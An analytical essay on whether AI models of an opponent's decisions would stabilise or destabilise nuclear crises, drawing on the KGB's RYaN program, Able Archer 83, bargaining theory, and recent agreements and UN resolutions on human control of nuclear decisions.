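The KGB started running the model in 1979. It had reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without such a model. The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

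The program gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored Soviet power against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received the results every month. The advisory board repeated a claim, whose source is still secret, that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of falling below 40. But the board found no link between the model and any military plan, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. It suspected that the leaders found a numerical answer convincing because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

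The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes an article in American files about a Soviet method that had "cataloged and computerized" the world balance of power. The article praised the results as "highly objective, empirically provable".

The model's objectivity was limited because it did not test the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. The model could have measured the Soviet decline correctly and still been wrong about the danger, because the United States was not planning an attack.

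The KGB also looked for direct signs of an attack. In May 1981 its head, Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader the following year, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was preparing for war. Moscow asked its officers abroad to watch the movement of gold, jewellery and paintings on Wall Street, and to monitor banks, slaughterhouses and post offices in Britain. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new.

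None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was near, according to the advisory board. They sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow kept asking for them. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Another report described a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. The officers usually left out their sources, so Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from a spy's discovery. Reports that officers would have sent whether or not an attack was coming were not evidence of one, but they increased the leaders' fear, which led to more reports.

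RYaN therefore supports the claim that a government can feed bad evidence into a system that looks scientific. It fits the rest of the argument less well, because it made the government using it more fearful, whereas the argument is that a model will make its owner bolder. A state that is confident it will be attacked is encouraged to strike first, while one that expects its opponent to surrender is encouraged to make threats.

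### How close Able Archer 83 came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. That year the staffs tested new procedures for sending the orders, and in their messages they moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to a general alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads.

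The Soviet Union reacted more strongly than it had to earlier exercises. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, noticed the higher alert and advised against matching it. The Soviet alert had ended by 11 November. The advisory board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but it could not tell how worried they were. It concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations "on a hair trigger". But American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war.

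Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that most of the evidence for a near-war comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Later authors relied on his books, but none of the documents he smuggled out links RYaN to the exercise. Historians who have used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies have generally found less alarm than those who relied on Western sources, and Russian memoirs of the period do not mention Able Archer. In July 1981, two months after warning the KGB conference, Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one.

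American intelligence was divided too. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts wrote in December 1983 that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. A later study published by the CIA (1997) concluded that it was closer to the truth to see Soviet fears as genuine than as propaganda.

There is good evidence that Soviet leaders were anxious in the early 1980s, but only thin evidence that Able Archer nearly led them to attack. The Soviet alert still needs explaining, since the board's account of it seems to rest largely on American surveillance of Soviet units rather than on Gordievsky. Some Soviet commanders probably took precautions in case the exercise was a cover for an attack.

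It is even less likely that a computer caused the alarm. Miles found that RYaN was still a "fledgling" research project in November 1983. This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since 1979, unless the calculation of relative power worked but the wider warning system did not. Nobody has shown that the model's output brought the Politburo close to war.

### Folly, persuasion and false certainty

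Later writers worry that AI will be much more convincing than a monthly score. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, an essay for the Orion Policy Institute, Calabria (2026) argues that AI will weaken deterrence by making leaders overconfident, above all in a crisis. A leader might overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's nuclear forces are and try to destroy them in a first strike. Better systems may not remove the danger. Calabria expects them to make fewer routine errors but to be better at persuading leaders, deceiving them or reinforcing an existing urge to attack.

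In Schelling's model, this kind of overconfidence raises *h*, the gain a leader expects from striking first. If he raises *h* from 0.5 to 0.8 because of an AI's advice, he will strike when the chance of an enemy attack reaches 20% rather than 50%, even though the enemy has done nothing new.

Calabria accepts that the American arsenal is secure for now, and an honest estimate of *h* should be low because of its missile submarines. Greater accuracy also might not make overconfidence worse, because a leader who checks an AI adviser less as it improves is in more danger only if his trust grows faster than its accuracy. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think the systems already in use are risky enough, because they can amplify leaders' blind spots and flood them with information.

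Inadvertent escalation is a closely related problem. In the Cold War, the American political scientist Barry Posen warned that a conventional attack could unintentionally threaten an enemy's nuclear forces, for example by sinking submarines that happened to carry nuclear missiles. James Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) revisits such ideas and asks whether AI makes this kind of escalation more likely. An overconfident forecast could cause it, because the planners would send their warships deliberately but wrongly expect the rival leader to see a limited threat.

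Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, describes three ways in which simulated futures could distort a leader's judgement:

- Planners who see a simulation end in nuclear war again and again may start to treat an unlikely outcome as a normal one.
- An AI system may present an ambiguous act as clear evidence of hostile intent. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it limited the strike to avoid casualties, and a system might have recorded only an attack.
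- Each side may prepare for the war its simulations predict, and take the other's preparations as confirmation.

The planners in the strait would be too bold if their model wrongly predicted surrender, but Johnson worries mostly about leaders who become too sure that the other side will escalate. He illustrates his argument with fictional crises, which show how such mistakes could happen but not how often they would.

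### When acting on a forecast changes the opponent

Even a correct forecast can stop being true once someone acts on it. In an essay for CSIS, Johnson quotes the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". A leader who gives way remembers it, as do his generals and his rivals at home, so the same forecast may be wrong the next time.

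In March 1909 Germany pressed Russia to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. Russia, still weak after losing a war to Japan, gave way and then expanded its army. When Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia in July 1914, some German leaders hoped that Russia would stay out again, but Russian ministers argued that another retreat would ruin their country's standing. Russia's larger army and its alliance with France also influenced its decision. Russia mobilised, and Germany declared war. A model trained on the crisis of 1909 would probably have wrongly predicted that Russia would back down again.

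Suppose the rival leader in the strait has a 95% chance of backing down the first time the planners press him, and the chance falls by five percentage points each time he gives way. The chance that he backs down three times in a row is about 73%. If he does, the chance that he backs down a fourth time is only 80%, too low to justify pressing him again, but a model trained on the record would have only examples of him yielding. This could happen even if he weren't trying to deceive the model, as a player in a security game might be.

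Fear can also make a rival less likely to yield. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that, in Payne's simulation, a model stepped back only 18% of the time after its opponent used tactical nuclear weapons.

The planners may learn little from their own decisions, because they press the leader only when the model predicts success. When it predicts that he would fight, they hold back and never find out whether it was right. Similarly, if a state prepares for a predicted attack and none comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the preparations may have deterred the enemy. The planners could withhold some forecasts from decision-makers and check their accuracy later. This would show how well the model predicts the leader when nobody acts on its forecasts, but not how he would respond to a threat that nobody makes.

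### Misjudging a rival without a model

Leaders have long been overconfident about their rivals, as the Germans were in 1914. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence among four biases that affect leaders, along with the "illusion of validity", which is unjustified faith in one's own predictions. Authoritarian leaders are freer to act on such biases. A leader who is 99% sure that his rival will back down might even show more restraint if a model put the chance at only 85%.

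The important comparison is therefore between decisions made with a model and decisions made without one, and a more accurate forecast can still lead to a worse decision. Suppose the true chance that the rival backs down is 88%. The planners' staff estimate it at 78%, and the model's forecast is 93%. The model's forecast is closer, but it is above the 91% threshold, so the planners press him even though the true chance is too low to justify it. If they had relied on their staff's estimate, they would have held back.

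A model can also output an estimate of its uncertainty. It is calibrated if events it gives a 95% chance happen about 95% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes calibrated trust the goal for people as well, since they can trust a technology more than its performance warrants and later trust it too little.

But a good overall score can hide failures in crises. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, each with 95% confidence, of which 980 are about routine patrols and protests and 20 are about crises. If it gets 938 of the routine forecasts and 12 of the crisis forecasts right, it is right 95% of the time overall and looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is right in only 60% of the crises. A government would need to score crises separately, but most leaders face fewer than 20.

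People's overconfidence seems easier to reduce. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overconfident and that two minutes of training significantly reduced this. Most national security organisations do not systematically collect the data needed to find and correct such biases. The training improved officials' own judgements, but it may not make them more sceptical of a machine's.

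Planners can also require someone to argue against the forecast. The advisory board criticised American intelligence agencies for writing in 1984 that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war, when the United States knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. It wanted analysts to set out each major explanation, estimate how likely it was and assess the risk of wrongly rejecting it, which is a more structured remedy than adding dissent.

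Suppose the agencies had put the chance that Soviet fear was genuine at 20%. If ignoring genuine fear would do 100 units of harm and taking unnecessary care would do 5, ignoring the fear does 20 units of harm on average, while taking care does at most 5. The agencies should therefore take care even though they think the fear is probably propaganda. This method would suit the planners in the strait because they would have to consider the harm a war would do as well as the forecast. It still requires someone to think of the right explanation and give it a reasonable probability.

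### Do AI forecasts make officials bolder?

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether an AI forecast of an opponent's behaviour makes officials take more risks. The nearest evidence is mixed. In a 2024 wargame on Taiwan hosted by Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. In wargames about cyberattacks, the American political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider found that players routinely overestimated what offensive cyber weapons could do, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Her findings suggest that faith in a technology can make people bolder, although she studied weapons rather than forecasts.

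Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, suggests that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will trust, question or override the same machine advice differently from leaders who hold firmly to a doctrine. An average result could therefore hide a dangerous effect on a few people.

A useful experiment would give officials the same file on an invented crisis and randomly vary the forecast of whether the rival will back down. Some officials would get no forecast, some an AI forecast of 95%, some an AI forecast of 80%, and some the 95% forecast attributed to a human analyst. Pressing harder after a 95% forecast is sensible if the forecast is good, so boldness alone would not prove overconfidence. To test for overconfidence, the researchers could give another group the 95% AI forecast and tell them that the rival had backed down in only 80% of past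 crises where this AI gave that forecast. Officials who understood the record would treat the forecast as 80%.

If the forecast raised the share of officials who chose pressure from 40% to 55%, researchers would need about 170 officials in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. A study with five groups would need about 850, fewer than half the number in the study of overconfidence. If officials were as likely to choose pressure after a forecast of 80% as after one of 95%, better-calibrated forecasts would do little to restrain them.

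## The argument that understanding an opponent prevents war

Leaders who have no opponent model still have to predict what their rivals will do, and they have often been wrong. In 1981 Britain announced that it would withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its main naval presence around the Falkland Islands. Argentina's military government took this as one of several signs that Britain would not fight for the islands, and invaded in April 1982. British officials had not expected an invasion so soon and had given no clear warning against one. Britain sent a fleet, and about 900 people died in the war.

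People who want governments to model their opponents think better understanding could prevent wars. Much of the theory behind this comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that leaders tend to see other governments as more hostile and better coordinated than they are, and to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. Threatening a rival that is already afraid frightens it into arming, which makes both sides less safe, while making concessions to an aggressor encourages it to demand more. A government therefore needs to know which kind of rival it faces.

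In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and first published the essay in RealClearDefense. He wants humans to keep the decision to launch, but he also wants the Pentagon to build a model of Chinese decision-making from profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed objectives, and each side's forces and stakes.

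He invents a forecast of how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The forecast is a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China does nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

A forecast like this could prevent a disaster without being very precise. Suppose the United States values destroying the base at 1 and a nuclear reply at -20, leaving aside conventional losses. The attack makes sense only if the chance of a nuclear reply is below about 5%. Officials who guessed 2% would go ahead, but a model's estimate of 12%, which is Peters's total, or even 8% would give them reason not to.

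Leo Keay makes a more modest case in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He thinks AI is useful for mapping the ways a crisis could develop, not for predicting which one will happen. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the regional war, well before its state was in danger of collapse. Exercises with human players produced similar results. A planner who had assumed that opponents would use nuclear weapons only to save their regime might become more cautious about trying to defeat them quickly.

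### Would a better model prevent mistakes?

Real forecasts of nuclear escalation vary far more than Peters's example suggests. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites one set of estimates that ranged from 0.02% to 0.000000005%, a ratio of four million to one. Its own study also found extraordinary uncertainty, mostly because people disagreed about how escalation works, including which paths are most likely and how much the original crisis affects what follows. Forecasting can reveal such disagreements, which supports Keay's case for exploring many scenarios, but resolving them requires evidence from real crises, and War on the Rocks has objected that wargames played by language models mainly produce data about language models.

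New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* proposes judging an AI aid against what leaders rely on without it, which is a low standard. But understanding a rival well for a time can also leave a government worse off. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. The belief rested on authentic information from a source close to the Egyptian leadership. President Anwar Sadat dropped the condition in late 1972, but Israeli analysts kept explaining away Egypt's preparations until almost the last day.

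Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned in November that, with AI, states would have to keep track of complex technical systems as well as other states' intentions. Fausto accepted that AI could improve states' awareness of a situation.

The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) applies the idea of tailoring deterrence to each opponent in wartime as well as peacetime, and recommends that planners link each action to the enemy's choices about escalating or stopping. Advocates of tailoring face a different difficulty, because what a leader values most may be the most dangerous thing to threaten. In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, part of a policy of threatening what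 Soviet leaders valued most. American planners thought this included the leaders' control of their country, so they planned for strikes on the leadership and its command posts. The threat may well have suited its target, but it also gave Soviet leaders more reason to fear the decapitating strike that RYaN was meant to detect.

### When interests clash

Two governments can understand each other and still want the same islet. In 1995 the American political scientist James Fearon showed why a dispute like this should not by itself cause a war. Suppose the islet and the gas around it are worth 100, and the two sides can divide them. The planners' state has a 60% chance of winning everything in a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the planners and 40 − 20 = 20 to the rival leader. Any division that gives the planners between 40 and 80 is better for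 both sides than war.

The danger comes from not knowing the least the other side will accept. Suppose the planners know that war would cost the rival either 20 or only 5. In the first case he will settle for 20, and in the second he will fight for anything less than 35. If they think there is an 80% chance that the cost is 20, demanding 80 for themselves yields an average of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72. Demanding 65 would avoid war but yield only 65, so they demand 80 and accept a one-in-five chance of war. With a perfect opponent model, they would know which demand to make, and there would be no war.

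That is the best case for modelling as a stabiliser, but it depends on what the planners believed beforehand. If they had seen a 50% chance that the rival would concede 80, demanding it would have been worth only 60 on average, so they would have chosen the safe demand of 65. A perfect model would then prevent no war, but it would let them take 80 instead from a rival that would concede rather than fight.

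Fearon also described conflicts that better understanding does not resolve. Suppose the planners expect their chance of winning to fall permanently to 30% next year. The rival could then hold them to 30 − 20 = 10 in every later settlement, whatever he promises now, while a war today that settled the matter permanently would be worth 40. The better they understand his incentives, the less they will trust his promise. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that the American economy was far larger than theirs, and they attacked partly because an oil embargo was weakening them every month. They also misjudged how Americans would react to Pearl Harbor, so better understanding might still have helped.

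A misreading can even postpone a war. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France gave Adolf Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, largely in the hope that his demands were limited. If they had understood him, they might have fought a year earlier. Jervis accepted that wars can happen without misperception. The argument therefore holds only for wars that come from misjudging an opponent's limits, such as the Falklands War.

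### Who can predict, and who can steer

How far modelling an opponent steadies a crisis also depends on who has the model and whether they can change what the other side sees. The four cases below show how the dispute over the islet might go if each side would lose 20 in a war.

| | Without the power to steer | With the power to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can predict | They agree on the odds and settle somewhere between 40 and 80 for the planners | Each may dismiss the other's strength as staged, and no division satisfies both |
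| Only the planners can predict | They demand close to 80 | They demand up to 90, and risk war if he discovers why he agreed |

The most stable case is one where both sides can predict each other's decisions but neither can steer them. Each side knows roughly how far the other will go, so neither gains much by bluffing, and reassurances are still informative because neither side can fake them at will. Even then, a forecast that the other side's leader would hesitate to retaliate could make a first strike look more attractive.

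When only one side can predict the other, its planners have a reason to push the rival to his limit, because the model lets them do so without fear of going too far. In the example, they keep the whole benefit of understanding him. The rival therefore has a reason to act tougher than he is, for instance by refusing a reasonable offer, which brings back some of the risk that the model removed. A state that is easy to misread might do better to explain its own limits, much as Schelling thought a state might benefit from improving an enemy's warning system.

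CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to affect how risky escalation looks, which gives some reason to think an imbalance matters less. But that finding is about AI in general, and it may not apply to a more personal advantage, such as a model of one leader's breaking point.

Planners who can steer the rival can change his limit as well as find it. If false reports convince him that he has only a 30% chance of winning, war seems worth 10 to him, and he will accept a division that leaves him with 10. The planners benefit as long as he believes the reports. If he discovers the deception before the deal is complete, he will fight rather than accept less than 20, and the planners may already have staked their reputation on getting 90.

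The outcome is harder to predict when both sides can steer each other. If each secretly convinced the other that it was likely to lose, both would settle for less and peace would become easier. But if each suspects the other of steering, it may dismiss real evidence of the other's strength and trust its own optimism. Suppose the planners come to think they have an 80% chance of winning, while the rival puts his own chance at 65%. They would need 60 to settle and he would need 45, which is more than the 100 available. This is the most dangerous of the four cases if the suspicion arises during a crisis, and it requires only that each side believes the other can steer.

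### Can prediction be kept apart from steering?

Advocates of modelling want the stability of the first case, but the same tool can be used in the others. In Peters's essay, a commander who has to respond to a Chinese nuclear strike gives the model a list of possible strikes, and it estimates which would most likely end the war and which would most likely bring a full nuclear response. The model was first used, on Hainan, to avoid a mistake, but here the commander uses it to find the strike that would lead China to make the decision the commander wants. This is steering, even though a successful choice might save millions of lives.

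The two uses require the same knowledge. The forecast about the letters did not show what would change the leader's mind, so a forecast like it is of little use for avoiding mistakes either. Officials who want to avoid provoking him need to know how he would react to something they have not yet done. Once a model can predict his reaction to one option, planners can run it on 200 and sort the results by how likely he is to withdraw.

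A government could let analysts use the model to ask about options that officials had already proposed, but forbid them to search for new ones. It could also ask whether a plan would still work if the rival learned of it. An honest promise to leave an islet alone would pass this test, but a forged survey of a river crossing would not. These rules might improve the government's conduct, but a rival could not see whether it followed them.

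### Agreements and crisis channels

Governments have proposed or adopted several restraints on AI in nuclear crises, and most of them protect machines or the chain of command.

| Restraint | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover influence on a leader's judgement? | Could others detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated channels between leaders | Several in use | Only by exposing forged messages | Usually, for a forgery |
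| Pledge not to interfere with nuclear command | Proposed | No | Sometimes, if the victim finds the intrusion |
| US-Chinese statement on human control | Political commitment since November 2024 | No | Very unlikely |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Adopted in December 2025, not binding | Mentioned as a concern, not prohibited | No procedure for checking |

Channels are the most practical of these because they work even if neither side trusts the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which the White House calls "super intelligence" incidents. This channel might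 help if an AI agent from one country damaged a network in the other. A leader who suspected the other government of distorting his intelligence reports could also use it to ask questions, but that government would be the one answering.

The idea of protecting nuclear command from interference is older than AI. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2014 Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested that Washington seek an understanding with Moscow and Beijing against cyber intrusions into nuclear command. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear planner proposes banning AI-directed strikes on nuclear command and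 warning systems, and dismisses unverifiable arms control as "theater".

By that standard, a ban on destroying a radar station is workable because everyone would see the damage. A ban on intrusions is much weaker because victims may never find the software, and spying software can look much like sabotage software. Neither ban would cover a false report that reached a president through newspapers, diplomats or his own analysts.

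On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. The commitment rules out letting a machine launch by itself. But a president who ordered a launch because he believed an AI summary that a rival had distorted would still keep the commitment, since a human made the decision. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a president had weighed the AI's advice or simply approved it.

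Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least in the American account. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

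### The United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies that guarantee it. The preamble expresses concern that AI could increase "induced distortions in decision-making environments", a phrase broad enough to include attempts to steer a leader by deliberately misleading them. The resolution's demands don't prohibit anyone from causing such distortions.

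The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. No nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Voting against it did not necessarily mean opposing human control, since the resolution itself quotes a British and French policy of keeping humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". That policy is broader than the US-Chinese statement because "informing" covers the preparation of advice, though a human analyst can still pass on a planted report.

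The subject was on the Assembly's agenda again in autumn 2026. In October, India said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A wider resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5 in 2025, with the United States and Russia both voting no. It led to the first UN meeting on military AI, an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

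On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Libby Flatoff's statement there, the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), urged delegates to press the five main nuclear powers to begin technical talks on the risks of AI in nuclear systems and in systems with both nuclear and conventional uses. Such talks could cover the quality of the information that reaches leaders, which the existing promises leave out.

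Another Assembly resolution, adopted in 2025 by 147 votes to 5 with 26 abstentions, is closer to Jervis's concern. The text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) calls on states to reduce nuclear risks from "miscalculation, misperception, miscommunication or accident". It asks for more dialogue and better crisis arrangements but does not forbid states from causing misperception.

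### What international law says

International law has no general rule against covertly influencing another government's decisions. The closest is the rule against intervention. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful when a state uses coercion over matters another state may decide freely, including its foreign policy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a legal experts' study of how international law applies to cyber operations, distinguishes coercion from persuasion and propaganda. Coercion in this sense takes away a state's freedom of choice. A steered leader still makes the choice, so most steering seems to fall outside the rule.

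Some governments interpret coercion more broadly. In 2020 New Zealand said that coercion could include subtle means of control, such as a sustained disinformation campaign that seriously undermined another country's response to a pandemic. By that reasoning, corrupting the intelligence a president receives during a nuclear crisis might be unlawful. The victim would still have to show who did it and what they intended, which it could seldom do without exposing its own sources.

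The submarine in the strait may raise a clearer legal problem than the letter, because the UN Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it. Once a war has begun, the law permits much more deception, including decoys, mock operations and false information. The main form it prohibits is perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to kill an enemy.

The law protects a government's judgement most directly when the government signs a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invalidate its consent if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud or by bribing its representative. This would not help the rival leader if he recalled his ships because of a letter, since he would not have signed a treaty.
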